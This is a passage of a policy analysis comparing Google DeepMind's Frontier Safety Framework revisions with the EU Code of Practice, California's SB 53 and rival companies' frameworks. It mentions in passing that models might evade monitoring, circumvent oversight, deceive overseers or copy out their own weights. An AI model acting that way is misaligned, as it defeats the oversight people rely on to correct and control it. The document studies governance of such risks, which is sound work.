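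The lighter evaluations are quick, often automated tests that help a signatory notice a jump in dangerous capabilities before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind writes only that its capability evaluations "may be triggered, for example," when a pre-training or post-training run ends. In the November 2025 edition of its example framework, METR suggests testing whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or goes to new teams, though even METR leaves the reasons blank for the developer to fill in. Google DeepMind's sixfold rule in version 1.0 was nearly as exact, but by version 2.0 the company promised only to test "regularly". It could have come closer to satisfying the Code by restoring the old rule and adding a sentence to justify it.

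A signatory may give its estimated dates for reaching higher tiers as ranges or probability distributions, and it must explain its assumptions. For example, it might estimate a 50% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within 18 months. Google DeepMind must already be making rough forecasts like this to set its alert thresholds, but it publishes none. These forecasts are probably the most commercially sensitive item on the list, because rivals and investors would learn a lot from an estimated date for automating a research team's work.

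The requirement on outside input is much easier to meet. A signatory has to say whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. It can answer no. Google DeepMind says it "may engage" outsiders where appropriate, which doesn't settle whether they influence the decision.

The judgement of overall risk is harder. Suppose a model poses four independent risks, each with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, which the company considers just acceptable. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 3.9%, which it might not accept. The risks may also compound. Google DeepMind describes machine learning R&D as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for other routes to severe harm. Yet under version 3.0 its reviewers consider a safety case for each CCL that a model has reached, and no step requires them to consider the total. The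 company might judge overall risk for individual models instead, since it publishes test results in separate safety reports and model cards, but the Code calls for the method to be in the framework.

### The missing governance councils

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies that might approve the response plan for a model past an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how the company was implementing the Framework. Version 3.0 names none of them and leaves the review of updates to unspecified "corporate governance bodies".

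The Code calls for more detail than version 2.0 had. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility into four parts: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or a similar body that the risk management is adequate. The Code presumes that a large company complies if, among other things, a board committee or independent council oversees risk management and the executive in charge of monitoring doesn't also run research or products.

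The three councils would have met some of these requirements, though not all. Google DeepMind removed them less than two months after Google announced that it would sign the Code. Their removal and the hedged section on misalignment are among the clearest cases of version 3.0 moving away from what the Code requires.

### Security level 2 and the Code's attackers

Measure 6.1 requires a "Security Goal", which says which attackers a company's defences should stop. The goal must cover two kinds of attacker in particular:

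- **Non-state external threats.** The Code describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
- **Insider threats.** These include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the staff, and models that copy themselves out.

Version 3.0 has no such goal. The nearest equivalent is its recommended security level for each CCL, which is level 2 for all three kinds of misuse. For CBRN, the company argues that the people who would gain most from the model have too few resources to be much of a threat to its weights. Even if that is true, a more capable thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

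Google DeepMind presents these levels as minimums for the whole industry and says its own security may commonly exceed them, so its actual defences may already meet the Code's standard. But the levels apply only to models that have reached a CCL. The Code covers every model with systemic risk throughout its life, unless a more capable model is already available to download. Version 3.0 doesn't specify which attackers Google would try to stop from stealing a model below every CCL.

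Level 2+, which Google DeepMind recommends for all three in version 3.1, adds protection against the same two kinds of attacker that Measure 6.1 names. This suggests that the company didn't think level 2 alone was enough to stop them. Most of the extra measures have a counterpart in the Code's appendix on security:

| Example given for level 2+ | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|
| Background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access | Background checks on staff who may get access to unreleased parameters |
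| Reviewing training data for signs of tampering | Checking training data for signs of tampering |
| Sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs | Sandboxes around models |
| Red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers | Frequent red-teaming |
| Incident response at all hours | A security team that handles incidents |
| Dedicated insider risk teams | Training staff to recognise and report insider threats |

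Most of these are standard precautions at any company with secrets to protect, so the matches alone are weak evidence. The explanations beside the levels are better evidence. Google DeepMind raised the level for cyber attacks but kept its argument that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It kept a similar argument for manipulation, and for CBRN it kept the point about poorly resourced attackers. If new research on these risks had prompted the change, the explanations should have changed too. A legal requirement that applies to every type of risk would explain why the company raised all three levels at once.

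### How version 3.0 scored

SaferAI, an organisation founded by Siméon Campos, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The phrases the paper quotes from Google DeepMind match version 3.0. The researchers scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. One researcher did the initial scoring for risk governance, another did it for the other three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

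| Area | Google DeepMind | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 12% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 20% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

SaferAI used a deliberately ambitious standard whose criteria resemble parts of the Code but weren't aligned with it, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that Google DeepMind met a fifth of the Code. SaferAI also judged whether a company had made a commitment, not the quality of that commitment, and marked down phrases such as "may consider". This partly explains why Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, used a broader range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Campos and Henry Papadatos, who both expected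 the Code to influence companies, are among the paper's authors.

The scores are more useful for showing where Google DeepMind differs from its peers. It was the only company to cover all four risk domains that SaferAI suggested, including manipulation. But it had the third-lowest score for governance, on which others had already published much more. A company that combined the best governance provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. Google DeepMind therefore had plenty of examples to copy, so it can't have left out governance provisions because the Code went beyond industry practice.

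That better explains why the judgement of overall risk is missing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and even a framework combining the best provisions would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation.

### Two readings of the gaps

The gaps may simply be evidence against the view that Google DeepMind wrote version 3.0 mainly to comply. The document fully covers only two of the ten requirements, and it drops the names of councils that would have helped with a third. A team working mainly to satisfy the AI Office should have covered more.

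Alternatively, Google DeepMind may have followed the Code where doing so was only a small burden. A promise to review the Framework every year is a small burden, and so is a manipulation threshold that no current model is close to reaching. The company may have left out forecasts because they could help rivals, and a method for judging overall risk because it would require research that nobody has finished.

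This second reading doesn't easily explain the omissions that would have taken little work to fix. Google DeepMind could have written a changelog in a page, answered the question about outsiders in a sentence, and left the councils in the text. The reading can explain these gaps only if it counts exposure to criticism as well as work. In a full changelog, the company would have had to justify its deletions as well as its additions, and the deletions included the sentence about putting development on hold and the two figures that made CCLs easier to measure. In their announcement, Flynn and colleagues mention none of these deletions and say only that the company had "sharpened" its definitions. SaferAI points out that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily distinguish reasonable adaptation from weaker commitments. Naming a council is also risky, because outsiders can ask whether it met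 and what it decided.

Almost any omission spares a company some criticism, so if criticism counts as a burden, selective compliance would explain nearly any set of gaps, including every gap in the table. Google DeepMind's actions as enforcement approached are a better test of the theory.

### The AI Office's copy

The text that matters under the Code is the unredacted framework, which the AI Office receives (Measure 1.4), although both readings assume it is the public version. Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective.

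Forecasts of future capabilities and details of how Google guards against its own staff are obvious candidates for removal. When it agreed to sign, Google warned about requirements that "expose trade secrets", so it would probably use this allowance. The changelog and the list of responsibilities are less sensitive, and version 2.0 had already made the councils public, but a summary can leave out harmless material too. A gap in the public text therefore can't show that Google broke its commitments under the Code. The AI Office might also still find an item inadequate even if it appears in the public text.

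Part of version 3.1 reads like a summary, though Google DeepMind doesn't label either version as one. In the new governance section, the company says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". Measure 8.1 requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Google DeepMind repeats the requirement as a statement of fact, without saying who is responsible for anything. The AI Office's copy may contain a fuller version, or this may be all Google has written.

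The AI Office can find out, using powers that took effect in August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) told companies to prepare for formal requests for documents and access to models, and warned that refusing a request or supplying inaccurate information may itself lead to enforcement. The AI Office doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Google's framework. Silence wouldn't imply approval, because the AI Act requires the office to treat what companies send it as confidential.

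### What version 3.1 closed

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 fifteen weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Besides the governance section and level 2+, it added a glossary, a changelog of six points and a risk management process in five steps:

1. Identify risks that could stem from the company's models, and decide which could be significant or severe.
2. Assess the "inherent" risk, meaning what the model could do without safeguards.
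3. Apply mitigations.
4. Assess the "residual" risk that remains.
5. Decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Most of this was already in version 3.0, but the first step is now closer to the Code's procedure. Under the Code, a signatory lists possible risks and analyses their characteristics before choosing which ones to pursue.

The largest addition is a pair of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. The CBRN TCL concerns the same poorly resourced attackers as the corresponding CCL but a lower level of harm. The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition matches the old instrumental reasoning level 1 almost word for word.

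Google DeepMind merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and gave it acceptance rules this way, but also moved the misalignment threshold down a class. A model that might significantly undermine human control reached a CCL in version 3.0, though only an illustrative one. In version 3.1, the same model counts as a risk of less than severe harm, and the company recommends no particular security level for it. Version 3.1 also removes instrumental reasoning level 2, which covered models that can evade monitoring.

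Several smaller edits also brought the text closer to the Code:

- Version 3.0 promised that Google DeepMind would *update* the Framework at least once a year. Version 3.1 promises a yearly *review*, which is what the Code requires.
- The acceptance rules no longer begin with "if, for example". The company can still accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate.
- Large internal deployments became "high-risk" ones. The glossary defines these by what staff use the model for, such as automating AI research, so a small team's project can now count.
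- The stray reference to "systemic risk" in section 5.1 became "significant and severe risk".

The last edit may help explain why TCLs exist. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by its "significant impact" on the EU market, which sounds like a lower bar than the severe harm behind a CCL. By replacing "systemic" with "significant and severe", Google DeepMind seems to treat TCLs and CCLs together as covering the same risks as the law. But in a short note added to the announcement of version 3.0, the company gives another reason for TCLs. It says they will help it spot less extreme risks sooner, which any careful developer might want to do.

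Together, the changes fit selective compliance better than the idea that Google DeepMind wasn't writing with the Code in mind. A company expecting questions from a regulator needs a governance section and a changelog, whereas neither new research nor an advance in AI capabilities creates that need. California's law, in force since January, could also have prompted these changes. The two requirements still wholly absent, the estimated dates and the judgement of overall risk, are among the hardest to publish.

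*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls the update "a meaningful improvement". It says other companies should consider something like TCLs, because earlier versions of the framework mostly tied safeguards to severe harm. It also says Level 2+ seems well timed, since AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat.

The researcher was less impressed by the definitions. The two CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google DeepMind doesn't explain how to tell them apart. The researcher considered the stealth threshold arguably the most important TCL to get right, but it is "notably vague", and Google DeepMind doesn't say which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google DeepMind also doesn't say when it would consult outside experts or what information it would give them. The researcher suggested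 that it publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports so that readers would learn more about the overall risk from its models.

The researcher most sharply criticized the governance section, which doesn't explain who makes which decisions, how staff escalate a concern, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

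## How far California's law can explain the revision

California's SB 53 was still a bill when Google DeepMind published version 3.0, but its text was public. Like the Code, it calls for a written framework, yearly reviews and attention to internal use, so some parts of version 3.0 that seem to come from the Code could have come from the bill.

### What a framework must describe

The framework rules in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Google easily passes the revenue test. The computing threshold is ten times the AI Act's, so a Google model could fall under the European duties but not the Californian ones.

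The chaptered text (the final version filed with California's Secretary of State) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The table compares this list, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, with version 3.0.

| Subject in SB 53 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | Links to other companies' policies and uses RAND's security levels, but describes no method |
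| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | CCLs |
| Mitigations based on those assessments | Security and deployment mitigations |
| Reviewing assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Yes for external deployment; for internal deployment, only past a machine learning R&D CCL |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | External evaluations "as appropriate" |
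| Updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures | Yearly update; new risk assessment after a material gain in capabilities |
| Protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer | Covers theft and leaks, not modification |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Not described |
| Governance that ensures the company follows these processes | Unnamed governance bodies |
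| Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Safety cases for research CCLs; an illustrative section on misalignment |

The framework has covered thresholds and mitigations since version 1.0, so their presence in the revision is not evidence that the law influenced it. If anything, the Legislature borrowed from the developers. It notes in the act's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

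A developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, and a sentence or two might be enough for some. But it must then comply with what it has published. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

### What a drafter could have known

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that already required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to cover testing, mitigations, outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response and risks from internal use. So a Google lawyer following the bill that month would have known most of the subjects in the table.

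The details were much less settled. In July, a catastrophic risk meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the committee was adding yearly outside audits from 2030. A second analysis with the same title, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a hearing on 11 September, lists what had changed since:

| Provision | July 2025 | Amended text of 5 September |
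|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cause of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million, in the committee's amendments | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030, in the committee's amendments | None |
| Level of detail | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
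| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Yearly review of the framework | Not in the bill as summarised | Required |

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 seventeen days after the amendments of 5 September and at most eleven days after the Legislature's final vote. That would have been enough time to change a few sentences, but probably not to design a new process and get it through internal review.

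The company also couldn't be sure that the bill would become law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. A second veto was less likely, because SB 53 was much narrower and drew on a report he had commissioned. Still, the final Code had been public since 10 July and Google had promised to sign it, so a drafter in September had much firmer rules to work from in Europe than in California.

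### Traces of SB 53 in version 3.0

Google DeepMind used almost none of the bill's distinctive language. The term "catastrophic risk" does not appear in version 3.0, and the word "catastrophic" appears only once, in a passage on automated AI research that the company kept from version 2.0. By contrast, the European term "systemic risk" appears in section 5.1.

Version 3.0 has no numerical threshold for harm either. Version 2.0's CBRN threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", but the new one refers only to harm "at severe scale". A Californian reader therefore can't tell whether a model that might contribute to 60 deaths would reach a CCL. But the missing number is weak evidence about the law's influence, since the Legislature had just halved its own figure and SB 53 doesn't require a company to repeat it.

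The July bill would also have required some unusual disclosures. A developer would have had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments, and the committee's amendments would have required it to disclose whether it could still shut down a model in an emergency. The final law dropped both requirements. A company preparing for the bill over the summer might have drafted something on them, but version 3.0 contains nothing on either.

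Google DeepMind's definition of stealth, the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms", resembles SB 53's reference to models "circumventing oversight mechanisms", but it predates the July text of the bill. The company had used it in version 2.0, five months earlier.

SB 53 more plausibly explains the yearly update, which was new in version 3.0, because the law also requires a yearly review. But the committee describes that requirement as a recent amendment, whereas the Code had required a yearly assessment since July. The Code also includes the two triggers for an earlier update that Google DeepMind adopted, and SB 53 includes neither.

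Because the Code explains the rule on rival models so poorly, the rule is worth checking against California's law. Under section 1.6, Google DeepMind may treat the "marginal risk" of a release as low if similar models are already public and have few safeguards. Newsom's expert report had also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but it used the term for risk beyond that of earlier technologies, such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so the exclusion doesn't apply when that source is a rival's chatbot. Google DeepMind's rule is therefore more lenient than the statute on this point.

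Californian language is unlikely to have entered the revision through METR's template, because METR (2025) based the August edition primarily on the Code and secondarily on common elements of company policies.

### Internal deployment

The best case for Californian influence is the rule that Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before large internal deployments of a model past a research CCL. Both laws cover internal use, but in different ways:

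| | Version 3.0 | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Large scale internal deployment" | "Use" by the signatory or others | Deciding to use a model "extensively internally" |
| Which models | Those past a machine learning R&D CCL | All models with systemic risk | All frontier models of a large developer |
| What the company does | Approves a safety case first | Proceeds only if the risks are acceptable | Reviews its assessments and mitigations as part of the decision |
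| When the wording became public | 22 September 2025 | 10 July 2025 | By 5 September 2025 |

The Code's coverage is broad, and METR (2025) reflects this in the August edition of its example framework by covering models "that we develop, make available on the market, or use". Unlike the Code, SB 53 singles out extensive use, and it groups the decision to use a model extensively with the decision to release one, much as Google DeepMind does in version 3.0. If either law explains the rule, SB 53 is the better fit.

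One problem with this explanation is timing. The July bill dealt with testing for risks from internal use, but the committee's summary of it didn't mention a review before extensive use. A drafter who got the idea from that clause could have seen it only in the amendments of 5 September, and would then have had to add it to the acceptance criteria, the safety case process and the announcement.

Second, Google DeepMind's rule is narrower than SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk from the internal use of any frontier model. If a model reached the CCL for cyber attacks but neither research CCL, Google DeepMind could give it to thousands of employees without a safety case, even though the statute specifically covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A company writing the rule to comply with California's law would probably have applied it to every CCL.

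The narrow rule makes more sense as a product of the company's own research on models that speed up work on their successors. Flynn and colleagues give this reason in the announcement, writing that large internal deployments "can also pose risk" when a model has advanced research abilities.

Google DeepMind and the Legislature may also have been responding to the same discussion. Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their warning that capable systems might learn to deceive their overseers. The experts also wrote that "policies that govern internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies." Anyone working on AI policy that summer could have come across the idea without reading a bill. SB 53 may have given Google another reason to adopt a rule that its researchers already wanted, but it is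 unlikely to have been the source of that rule.

### A reason to promise less

SB 53 might explain what Google DeepMind removed or weakened better than the Code does. The text that counts under SB 53 is the one on the company's website, whereas under the Code it is the AI Office's copy. Because a company can be fined under SB 53 for breaking a published promise, it has a further reason to hedge its commitments or delete them.

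Timing is less of an obstacle here. The July bill already required developers to implement their protocols and provided for a civil penalty, though it left the amount blank. A cautious lawyer could have started softening the Framework then.

The small fine makes it less likely that fear of California's law led Google DeepMind to hedge. The maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for Google compared with the European fines, although a public lawsuit by the Attorney General would hurt in other ways. If the company had hedged because of the law, it should have hedged at least as much once the law applied, but version 3.1 made the acceptance rules firmer, including those on misalignment. The evidence is mixed, though, because version 3.1 also added that the company may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific mitigations.

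### Version 3.0 becomes a legal document

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, notes that Google does not appear to have published a separate framework for California. Google also does not appear to have announced which document it relies on. It may not need to do either, because the law defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Version 3.0 was the current edition until 17 April, according to the dates on Google DeepMind's safety page. If Google had no other framework, version 3.0, which was written before the law was signed, had to serve as its California framework for three and a half months.

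Version 3.0 was an imperfect fit with California's law. The clearest gap was incident response, which the framework doesn't describe. Another was the use of national and international standards, which the Governor of California (2025) listed first when summarising the law's transparency rules. Google may have covered these subjects in other documents, and it is unclear how much detail the statute requires.

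The GovAI researcher also described version 3.1's use of "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind" as a change from earlier versions, but version 3.0 already used only "Google" in its text, for example in the research CCL about "any team of researchers at Google". The name therefore can't be a response to SB 53 taking effect, although it fits a law that places its duties on the company that trains a model and counts its affiliates' revenue. Google was also the company that signed the Code, which would be reason enough to use its name in September.

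Several other edits in version 3.1 do resemble the statute:

| SB 53 | New in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Deciding when models are "substantially modified" | The company determines "whether a substantial modification has been made" |
| Protecting weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" | Security against "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" |
| "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" | "Detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" |
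| Governance practices "to ensure implementation of these processes" | A governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes" |
| Risk "resulting from the internal use" of models | Periodic assessments of stealthy models, since risks can "manifest through internal use" |

Some of these also have other explanations. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and "substantial modification" is a common legal phrase that also occurs in an older Californian law on training data. The references to unauthorized modification are stronger evidence of California's influence. Google DeepMind added them throughout the document, including in the reasons for its CBRN security level, where version 3.0 had mentioned only theft and leaks.

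The governance section seems to draw on both regimes. Its opening sentence follows SB 53's item on governance, and the next repeats the Code's wording on responsibilities. Google DeepMind had also added a link to Anthropic's SB 53 framework, so someone working on version 3.1 had probably seen how a rival handled SB 53's list.

This pattern matches the compliance account, under which there would be little trace of SB 53 in September 2025 and more once the law applied. Under the research account, there would be no trace at either date.

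Version 3.1 was also the first revision that Google had to justify publicly. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a material change to its framework within 30 days, with "a justification for that modification", so Google's deadline was 17 May 2026. In the note it added to the September announcement, Google explained the new Tracked Capability Levels but gave no reason for raising the security levels or removing the second instrumental reasoning threshold.

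## What other developers did under the same rules

If the law prompted Google DeepMind's changes, then after July 2025 other companies that signed the Code should also have moved towards its four specified risks and its language on acceptable risk, and companies that refused to sign should have moved less.

By September 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, but it counts as a signatory here because that chapter is the one that calls for a framework. Meta isn't on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

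### Six rivals compared

The table compares version 3.0 of the Framework with the documents of six rivals. Most of the 2025 dates come from the Future of Life Institute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR updated in December 2025, lists the risks that each main policy covered that year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) gives the year of Microsoft's framework.

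Few companies set out acceptance criteria as such, so for most main policies the table instead shows whether, according to METR, the company states conditions for halting deployment or development. "Partly" means a document covers something close to loss of control, such as automated AI research. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Company and document | Date | Manipulation | Loss of control | Acceptance criteria | Names the law |
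|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes, except for misalignment | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No | Partly | Halts deployment and development | — |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Not among the risks announced | Yes | — | SB 53 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No | Yes, as sabotage | No pledge to pause | SB 53, in a footnote |
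| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | No | Partly | Halts deployment and development | — |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Yes, without tiers | Yes | Yes | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | No | Yes | Halts deployment | — |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | No | Partly | Halts deployment and development | — |
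| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | By December 2025 | No | Partly | Halts deployment | — |
| Meta (did not sign), Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | No | No | Halts deployment and development | — |

The main policies alone give the compliance account little support. Five months after the final Code came out, Google was the only signatory in the table whose main policy covered manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies predated the final Code, so they aren't evidence of how either company responded to it.

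xAI is a better test because it published its framework less than three weeks after the Article 55 duties began. It covered loss of control, and it included CBRN and cyber weapons under malicious use, but it left out manipulation. Signing the safety chapter therefore didn't lead every company to add the missing risk to its public policy, at least not that quickly.

Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The compliance account predicts this for a company that refused to sign the Code, but the framework is dated four days after the final Code, so it would probably have looked much the same if Meta had been planning to sign.

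### The wider pattern

METR's survey covers twelve companies, including smaller developers such as Cohere and the South Korean company Naver. The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined them since. METR looked for nine common elements:

| Element | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
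| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Seven of the twelve companies have signed at least the safety chapter, but signing is a poor guide to what a policy contains. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which signed, and Meta and the Emirati company G42, which didn't. Cohere signed and has only four. (Cohere may have had no reason to follow the safety chapter, which concerns only the most advanced models.)

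The common structure is also older than the Code. METR found most of these elements in August 2024, three months before the Code's first draft, when it compared the three policies then available. In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observed that frameworks increasingly shared a high-level structure but often differed in terminology and process. It cited a 2024 Frontier Model Forum publication for this, so the structural convergence can't be a response to the final Code.

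Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA, which didn't sign the Code, covered manipulation. NVIDIA's potential risks were cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and "unlawful discrimination at-scale". That looks like a list from the Code's drafting process, in which large-scale discrimination was one of the main risks before the drafters demoted it. If NVIDIA did take its list from a draft, the Code influenced a company that didn't sign it, and comparing signatories with non-signatories will understate the Code's effect.

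Even so, the law hadn't made company policies very similar by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company combining the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, while the median score was 18%. It also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without a clear justification, so Google DeepMind's unexplained deletions weren't unusual.

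### Why Anthropic and OpenAI have two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It also sets out capability tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

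Anthropic said the new document would serve as its compliance framework "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its own view of best practice, even where that differed from the law. The risks Anthropic announced don't include manipulation. SB 53 doesn't require companies to cover manipulation, but the Code does, so Anthropic must cover it somewhere else to meet its European commitments, perhaps in the AI Office's copy.

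OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

One reason for having two documents is that the companies and the law define disaster differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its compliance document, like SB 53, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as existential threats, and a footnote leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance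 frameworks". A company with one document has to use the lower threshold or include both. Google DeepMind seems to have tried to include both in version 3.1, with its thresholds for "significant" and "severe" harm.

A separate compliance document also leaves a company freer to change its own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company added high-stakes sabotage as a risk category, removed radiological and nuclear risks, and dropped its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework it had published two months earlier included all the removed subjects, so Anthropic could move its voluntary policy away from the Code's list without removing anything from that framework.

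### Was the separation necessary?

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher writes that two separate documents weren't necessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI.

Having two documents does make it harder to tell which promises count. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks overlap, and its compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. More seriously, a company may be able to avoid California's fines for breaking its more ambitious promises by keeping them out of its SB 53 framework, though a court could look at a document's contents rather than its title.

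When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition increased. Yet two months later it dropped its best-known commitment, to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, from its voluntary policy. It did so openly, explaining that a company that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund first criticized this, but came to think that honesty about such constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

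A single document, on the other hand, gives lawyers a reason to soften ambitious promises, as may have happened to the misalignment section of version 3.0. Separate documents are easier to defend if a company's voluntary policy goes further than the law. Anthropic's partly does, since the company now publishes Risk Reports on the overall risk from its models. But its voluntary policy covers less than the Code requires on cyber attacks and manipulation.

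### What an openly legal document looks like

OpenAI's compliance document is useful for judging version 3.0 because its purpose is clear. It contains several of the phrases that version 3.0 shares with the Code. One of its security headings is "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", although the heading just above it refers to "model weights". OpenAI also promises to document a "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", and to update its reports if the basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined".

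OpenAI probably took these phrases from the Code. It could have borrowed them from Google DeepMind, whose version 3.0 had been public for eight months, but it kept the word "systemic", which Google DeepMind had removed. OpenAI was openly writing for the Code and produced the same phrases that appear without explanation in version 3.0, which makes it more likely that Google DeepMind's staff also worked from the Code.

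Version 3.0 shares some of its gaps with OpenAI's document, which was written for the law. The public version of OpenAI's document has no estimated dates for reaching higher tiers and no method for judging all the risks together, so their absence from version 3.0 is weak evidence of whether Google DeepMind wrote it for the same purpose. Other gaps are harder to dismiss. OpenAI describes how it responds to incidents, makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and promises a changelog that gives reasons for changes. Version 3.0 has nothing comparable.

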